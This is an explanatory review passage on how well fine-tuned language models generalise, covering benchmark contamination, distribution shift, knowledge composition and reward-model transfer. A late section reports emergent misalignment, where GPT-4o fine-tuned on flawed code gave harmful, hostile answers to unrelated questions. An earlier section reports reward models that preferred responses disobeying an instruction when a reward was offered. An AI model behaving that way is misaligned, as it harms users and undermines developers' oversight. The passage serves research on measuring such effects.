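The base model may also have seen the fine-tuning data, which raises training accuracy rather than held-out accuracy. *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines two public collections of programming examples, with about 222,000 and 111,000 entries. For each example, the paper averages the loss on the 20% of tokens that the base model found least likely. A low average suggests that the model has seen the text before, because it can predict even the hardest parts.

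The base models' figures overlapped substantially with those of the same models after fine-tuning on the data. Wang and colleagues conclude that the base models had already memorised much of it. For comparison, they used invented author biographies, which the models could not have seen, and these looked much less familiar. Newly written code would be a better comparison, because code follows strict rules and may be easier to predict than biographies even when it is new.

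Wang and colleagues argue that this familiarity hinders learning. When, before fine-tuning, they removed the 10% of one collection that the model had memorised most, it solved substantially more test problems at the first attempt. The benefit depends heavily on how much data a developer removes, and finding the right amount takes several fine-tuning runs.

If a base model has already seen the training data, its training accuracy is high before the first weight update. Suppose it gets 85% of its future training examples right because it has seen them, and 60% of new ones. Fine-tuning did not cause this 25-point gap. Because training accuracy often ends near 100% anyway, the effect of having seen the data shows up mainly in the starting accuracy.

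If the base model saw the fine-tuning examples during pretraining, it has probably also seen held-out examples from the same public collection. Accuracy then starts high on both splits, and the gap looks small even though the model hasn't been tested on anything new. Scoring the base model on both splits can't show whether this has happened, because a high score can mean either that the examples are easy or that the model has seen them.

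### What happens on fresh questions

Researchers can check a test set by building a new one in the same way and comparing the scores. Recht and colleagues did this for two image benchmarks in 2019, before large language models were common. Scores fell by more than sampling error could explain, so the cause was either years of tuning on the old test sets or harder images in the new ones. To separate these, they compared many models. The newest and best models dropped less than older ones, whereas they should have dropped most if years of tuning had inflated the old scores. On CIFAR-10, the best model went from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older network went from 88.5% to 77.5%, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

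Recht and colleagues found that accuracy depended heavily on how the test images were chosen. They built three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, using different selection rules based on how many annotators agreed with the label. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set with one rule and 2.1 points higher with another. A drop in accuracy on a new test set is therefore evidence that the old one was contaminated or overused only if the two sets are equally hard. The researchers also could not rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount.

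Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match those in GSM8K, including in difficulty. Annotators who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

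Some language models dropped by as much as 8% on the new problems, and several families, such as Phi and Mistral, did worse on them at almost every size. Models that gave the old test questions a higher probability tended to drop more, which suggests that these models had partly memorised the questions. The strongest models of the time hardly dropped. A capable model can also have a contaminated score. For example, Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

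By 2026, the strongest models had nearly perfect scores on such problems, so recent tests use harder ones. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, automated the work. For each original problem, a language model writes a template, a program that picks new values and a program that computes the answer. The answer program must give the known answer for the original values. Sixteen models then answered each question five times:

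| Problem set | Original problems | New versions | Change (points) | Models that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (easy, widely known) | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME (hard, little known) | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 (hard, widely known) | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 (hard, widely known) | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 | 16 of 16 |

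AIME is an American school mathematics competition. Only the hard and widely known sets show a clear drop, and the drop is twice as large for the set that had been public a year longer. In some cases a model reused part of the original solution, such as the assumption that a grid is square, in a version of the problem where it no longer held.

This is strong evidence that the models were familiar with the original AIME problems, though each year has only 30 of them, and changing the values may make some problems harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Cheng and colleagues propose a more decisive test that would include a problem set published after all the models had finished training. If familiarity explains the drop, only the older sets should show one.

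Scores also fall when coding tasks are altered. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes 89 software tasks with slightly altered requirements or starting code. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the altered tasks, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The comparison has no control like Beyond-AIME, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the altered tasks being harder.

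### Fine-tuning every model before comparing them

Some models were trained on much more material like a given benchmark than others, which distorts comparisons even if no test question has leaked. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose giving every model the same preparation by fine-tuning it on the benchmark's training set before testing.

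They tried this with 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. They trained each model for five epochs at each of three learning rates, using a separate validation set to choose which checkpoint to keep and the test set for the final score. They then used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how similarly pairs of benchmarks ranked the models.

Without fine-tuning, the average correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52, which means they put about 76% of model pairs in the same order. With fine-tuning, it rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, agreed least with the other benchmarks before fine-tuning, and its average correlation with them rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

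The researchers conclude that much of the earlier disagreement came from unequal preparation. Fine-tuning also teaches every model the answer format, which would bring the rankings closer even if the models had equal knowledge of the subject. For a developer who plans to fine-tune, the reason the rankings move closer matters little, because the ranking after fine-tuning is the relevant one. The method takes far more resources than ordinary testing, including a training set for each benchmark, and it requires permission to fine-tune each model.

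Training every model on the GSM8K training set does not correct for leaked test answers. A model that had memorised most of the test set would keep its advantage, so the method still needs test questions that none of the models has seen.

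## Does a small gap carry over to different kinds of data?

Even a held-out set that is really unseen comes from the same source as the training examples. The people who use a fine-tuned model may bring longer documents, harder questions or another style of writing. The total fall in accuracy from the training examples to such shifted data is the sum of two differences:

training accuracy − shifted accuracy = (training accuracy − held-out accuracy) + (held-out accuracy − shifted accuracy).

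The first bracket is the generalisation gap, and the second is the shift drop. A model that scores 90% on its training data, 89% on held-out data and 60% on shifted data has a gap of 1 point and a shift drop of 29. If it had scored 88% on the shifted data, the gap would still be 1 point.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B were fine-tuned on artificial problems that chain simple steps together. Both models got 100% of same-distribution problems right, so neither could have a positive gap. On new combinations of the steps, the Llama model scored 8.52% and the Qwen model 0.01%, which are shift drops of about 91 and 100 points. When the problems included steps that were missing from the training data, both scored 0%. The paper counts only exact matches as right, which is harsh. But when the researchers changed the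 number of steps, the outputs were also far from the right answers by edit distance, the number of changes needed to correct them.

### Facts a model can recall but not use

Teaching a model new facts is a more practical case. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* uses questions built from a biomedical and an academic database. In one example, the training questions cover the facts that embryos express the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets it. The test question is which drug targets a protein that embryos express. Six base models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each answered at most 6% of a sample of the training questions correctly, so nearly all the facts were new to them.

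After fine-tuning on the biomedical facts, the models recalled 98–100% of them but answered only 8–18% of the chained questions. These ranges cover runs in which one model learned 100 to 10,000 facts and runs in which models of three sizes learned 1,000. In a run with 10 facts, the model did better on the chained questions, getting two right, but there were only five.

The models did much better on questions about what two things have in common, such as which protein carries two particular drugs. They got 77–87% of these right on the biomedical facts. However, the shared protein is also the answer to the training question about each drug, so a model can answer correctly without combining the two facts.

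The recall questions are the training questions themselves, so these figures show the total fall of 80 to 90 points but not how much of it is gap and how much is shift drop. Holding back some of the facts for testing would not help, because a model can't work out an unseen fact from unrelated ones. A fair held-out set would contain reworded versions of the training questions.

The researchers' explanation is that fine-tuning stores a new fact in the early or late layers of the network, while the model combines facts in the middle layers. To test this, they took models that had finished training and did the following for each chained question:

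1. Run the question and record the model's internal state for the thing it names (here, the embryo) at every layer.
2. Run the question again, but at one layer replace that state with the one from another layer.
3. Let the model finish and check its answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers, and count the question as recovered if any pair gives the right answer.

This adds no information, so a recovered answer suggests that the fact was already in the model but in the wrong place. The table compares the result with two alternatives, a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and a control that copies in the state from an unrelated question:

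| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompt | Unrelated state | Own state, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

The control is weaker than it looks because it had one attempt per layer, whereas the main test had one per pair of layers. For Qwen2.5-3B, that is 36 attempts against 1,296, so the main test had many more chances to get the right answer by luck. In the largest model, the step-by-step prompt also recovers about 70% of what moving the state achieves. Part of the failure therefore comes from having to answer without first writing down the intermediate fact.

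If the explanation is right, ordinary fine-tuning can do little to fix the problem, because the training loss is already close to zero once the model recalls every fact. The researchers therefore added a term to the loss that pulls the state in a middle layer towards the state in a later one. Accuracy on chained questions rose from 8.5% to 16.6% in one Qwen model, from 9.6% to 18.7% in another, and by about 2 percentage points in two Llama models. Recall stayed near 98%. This supports the explanation, but the models still got more than 80% of the chained questions wrong.

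Some kinds of fact carry over better than others, and it may be possible to predict which ones from the base model. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) compares 17 relations, or types of fact, such as which city is a country's capital. A relation is linear if one simple mapping inside the model leads from the subject to the answer. In ten models, a relation's linearity before fine-tuning had an average correlation of about 0.87 with how well the fine-tuned knowledge generalised. With only 17 relations, the correlation for a single model can be off by 0.2 or more.

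### Easier and harder questions

Shifted data may also differ from the training data only in difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, examined this shift on six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. To rate the questions, they collected the published results of 4,354 to 5,870 language models on each benchmark and fitted a formula from educational testing:

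probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

The fit assigns each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score. A model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering it correctly. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's questions by difficulty and split them into ten equal bins. They fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time, for five epochs, and tested them on the other nine.

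Fine-tuning helped most on difficulty bins next to the training bin, and the benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. Fine-tuning sometimes made the model worse. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins but not on the harder half. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on easy ones. However, fine-tuning on ARC, a set of school science questions, made little difference on near or distant bins, and on GSM8K the Qwen models generalised moderately well while the Llama models did not.

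These results are less reliable for benchmarks with fewer questions. MMLU-Pro has about 1,200 questions per bin, but the smallest benchmark has about 76, so a single accuracy there can have a standard error of almost 6 points. The study also has no held-out score for the training bin, since the model had trained on all of it, so it shows how transfer weakens with distance but not how large the generalisation gap was to begin with.

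Earlier studies disagreed about whether training on easy questions carries over to hard ones. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Kordi and colleagues suggest that the disagreement comes partly from human ratings of difficulty, which often have little relation to how hard a question is for a model. Questions with longer answers tended to be harder in MATH (a rank correlation of 0.56) but slightly easier in MMLU-Pro (−0.28). A "hard" set chosen by people may therefore contain many questions that are easy for a model, which makes easy-to-hard transfer look better than it is.

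### Choosing a label or writing a text

How well fine-tuning carries over also depends on the type of task. In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on five tasks, with 2,000 to 6,000 examples each, and tested it on other datasets for the same task. In two of the three classification tasks, detecting paraphrases and judging whether one text follows from another, the fine-tuned models consistently beat the base model on the new datasets. In the third, judging sentiment, the best fine-tuned model only matched the base model.

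In the two writing tasks, the fine-tuned models did worse than the base model on the new datasets. A model fine-tuned to summarise one collection of news articles, for example, was worse at summarising another collection and at summarising reviews of scientific papers. On three of the four new writing datasets, more training examples did not improve performance.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of possible outputs. A classifier uses the same few labels on every dataset, while a good summary may look quite different from one dataset to the next. The writing scores probably exaggerate the effect because they are a form of ROUGE, which gives lower scores for a different style as well as for worse writing.

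### Reward models and other classifiers

Developers train language models using scores from a reward model, which rates the models' answers. A reward model has to score kinds of answers that its own training data did not contain, so shifts between the training data and the data it is used on matter especially. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran an early large test of 69 such shifts in *Generalization Analogies*. They trained reward models to pick the response that better followed an instruction, then tested them on other kinds of instruction.

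The reward models sometimes did well on different kinds of data. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on Python programming problems was 84% accurate on questions about US history. But the models often failed on tests that separated following instructions from merely sounding like helpful text. In one test, the instruction forbade something but mentioned a $100 reward for doing it, and the models often preferred the response that disobeyed.

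Clymer and colleagues then used their 15 hardest shifts to compare ways of training the same model. The last column gives each method's gain in accuracy over the untuned model, as a share of the accuracy the model could reach by training on the target data. The highest possible value was about 48%.

| Method | Same-distribution accuracy | Gain under shift |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 94% | 4% |
| Mass mean shift | 86% | 12% |
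| Contrastive representation arithmetic | 85% | 9% |
| Prompt tuning | 84% | −1% |

LoRA was the most accurate method on same-distribution data by 8 points, but mass mean shift gained three times as much as LoRA when the data distribution changed. Mass mean shift finds a direction in the model's internal activations that separates good responses from bad ones, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Among methods of this type, though, those with higher same-distribution accuracy also transferred better.

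The comparison is somewhat unfair to LoRA, since Clymer and colleagues picked the 15 shifts partly because standard fine-tuning did badly on them. On the broader group of shifts that they designed to be large but not misleading, LoRA and mass mean shift had the same average gain.

Recent work on larger preference datasets finds similar reversals. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one dataset of preferences about helpfulness and tested them on others. Their results also show why a raw shift drop can mislead. For each test dataset, they had a second model that trained on that dataset directly, so the drop splits into two further parts:

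shift drop = (accuracy at home − accuracy of the second model on the new data) + (accuracy of the second model on the new data − shifted accuracy).

The first difference measures how much harder the new data is, even for a model trained on it, and the second measures how much worse the original model does because it trained on other data. The table gives these differences for 8-billion-parameter models trained on the datasets' own labels. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

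| Model, training data → test data | At home | Shifted | Shift drop | Harder data | Failed transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | 79.3 | 61.0 | 18.4 | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 → UltraFeedback | 79.3 | 73.5 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Qwen, Anthropic Helpful → UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 75.2 | −3.9 | −6.1 | 2.2 |

In the last row, the model scores higher on the shifted data than on data like its training data, but only because the shifted data is easier. It still scores 2.2 points lower than it would have if trained on the shifted data. The datasets also differ in size, so the "harder data" column partly reflects how many training examples the second model had.

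Le and colleagues mainly studied reward models that learn from the labels of a smaller, weaker model. The Llama models that trained on HelpSteer3 were ranked very differently by the two kinds of test:

| Training method | HelpSteer3 (held-out) | Anthropic Helpful (shifted) |
|---|---|---|
| Staying close to the original model | 77.6% | 61.2% |
| Standard training | 75.7% | 54.4% |
| Extra loss that rewards confidence | 71.9% | 61.0% |
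| Labels based on written principles | 58.4% | 62.9% |

The method with by far the lowest held-out accuracy has the highest shifted accuracy. The figures are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations under 1 point, so chance does not explain the reversal. Le and colleagues propose the method in the first row, which penalises changes to the model's internal representations during fine-tuning. This method beats standard training on both tests here, but a Qwen model that used it on HelpSteer3 did worse on Anthropic Helpful than the small model that supplied its labels.

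Reward models also struggle when people want different things. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 cases that call for different preferences, and the best model picked the right response 49.27% of the time. The test has no same-distribution score for comparison, so this is evidence of low accuracy under varied preferences rather than of a large drop.

Work on another kind of classifier, detectors of AI-written text, suggests that developers can partly predict how much performance will drop on new data from how different that data is. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports tests of detectors that were trained on one language model's output and then applied to another's. Detectors transferred better between models with similar output. In one set of models, the rate at which a classifier confused the two models' texts had a correlation of 0.755 with the detector's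 performance on the second model.

### Changes in behaviour outside the task

Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers to questions unrelated to the task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. The model generalised well, writing insecure code on more than 80% of validation tasks. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers to selected unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model, a change that measuring the gap on coding tasks could not reveal. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the training code was secure or when the users in the training examples had asked for flawed code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026)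 reports misaligned answers to 26.8–34.5% of unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on medical, financial or sports data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) finds that the effect spreads widely but is usually strongest on tasks like the one in training. Low rates are harder to interpret. The critical paper *Position* (2026) reports that about 5% of models' coherent answers counted as misaligned after fine-tuning on unusual but harmless preferences.

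### When held-out accuracy does rank models correctly

There is also good evidence that models with higher held-out accuracy tend to do better on shifted data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a strong correlation between held-out and shifted accuracy in image models, including classifiers of satellite pictures and wildlife photographs. The correlation held across network designs, training settings, training set sizes and training lengths, but was weaker for some artificially damaged pictures and for images of tissue samples.

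Accuracy on shifted data can correlate strongly with held-out accuracy and still be much lower. If every model loses 20 points, the ranking stays the same but each model scores 20 points below its held-out accuracy. The correlation is also with held-out accuracy, not the gap, so it gives no reason to prefer the model with the narrower gap.

The reward models of Le and colleagues also include such a case. Six Llama models trained on UltraFeedback, or on a smaller model's labels for it, ranked in nearly the same order on HelpSteer3 as on held-out UltraFeedback data, with only the top two swapping places. From these two datasets alone, a developer would conclude that held-out accuracy is a safe guide, while the pair in the previous table would suggest the opposite.

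Sometimes the model that does better on held-out data also does better on different kinds of data, but by a wider margin. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares two designs of value model, which estimates during reinforcement learning how likely an unfinished answer is to succeed. One design had a modestly lower error on mathematics problems like those in training. Its advantage grew as the problems became less like the training problems, and on a set of AIME problems its error was less than half the other's.

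Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, studied fine-tuned language models more directly. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on 128 examples from a dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Then they tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. Within the OPT family, the largest model had the highest held-out accuracy and also did best on most of the other datasets. Comparing the largest models of the two families gives a different picture. All scores are accuracies after training on SNLI, and guessing gives 50%:

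| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (same distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

The two models are within 2 points of each other on held-out data. On shifted data, OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail but trails by 20 on PAWS, where it does no better than guessing.

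Boglioni and colleagues also asked whether doing well on one shifted test predicts doing well on another, after accounting for held-out accuracy. At many checkpoints in each run, they predicted the model's score on each shifted dataset from its held-out score and recorded the errors. If the errors on two datasets rose and fell together, the datasets would be measuring some common ability to generalise. The correlations were positive for some pairs of datasets and negative for others, and the sign could change from one model to the next, so a single shifted test set is a poor substitute for several.

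Models with nearly equal held-out accuracy can perform very differently on other kinds of data. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes 100 fine-tuning runs of one BERT model with different random seeds. The resulting models scored nearly the same on held-out data, but their accuracy ranged from 4% to 76% on one category of a test set designed to catch models that rely on shallow cues.

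### Naming the shifts in advance

A developer can list the ways real inputs are likely to differ from the training data, and build a test set for each before looking at any results. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own ward notes might list notes from another hospital, notes from next year, and notes about rare conditions.

In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had models compute probabilities in small networks of causes and effects. They trained on one type of question at a time and tested on all three types: what an observation implies, what an intervention would do, and what would have happened otherwise. The drop in performance when the training and test types differed generally shrank as the models grew from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

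On the third type, RLVR did worse than supervised fine-tuning when models were trained and tested on the same type, but when the types differed, it did better in models with 7 billion parameters or more. The supervised models answered without written reasoning, so the comparison is partly between answering with and without it.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to unwanted behaviour. Its benchmark, EMERGE, scores eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, before and after fine-tuning, on prompts from outside the training domain, and each set of prompts has a matched harmless set. It also tracks whether the model has become less capable, less coherent or more likely to refuse, since any of these could look like misalignment. Across 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, models with similar overall rates of misalignment often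 differed in which behaviours they showed.

Comparing with the base model is also useful for accuracy. If a fine-tuned model scores 60% on a shifted set where the base model scored 45%, fine-tuning has helped, even if held-out accuracy is 90%. If the base model scored 70%, fine-tuning has lowered accuracy there.

Developers have to choose the test sets before seeing the results, because searching through many test sets will turn up extreme scores by chance, just as picking the best of many runs does. Reporting only the lowest score may suggest a weakness that does not exist, and reporting only the highest may hide a real one.

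A test set from a new distribution need not be very large. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for a model chosen without looking at the evaluation prompts, and it also holds when those prompts come from a new distribution. With 1,000 such prompts and many sampled answers to each, the model's accuracy on the new distribution is at most 4.3 points below its measured accuracy, with 95% confidence. To make five such guarantees at once, a developer can allow each a 1% chance of error, for 5% in total, which widens the margin only to 5.1 points. The guarantees cover only the distributions that the test prompts came from.
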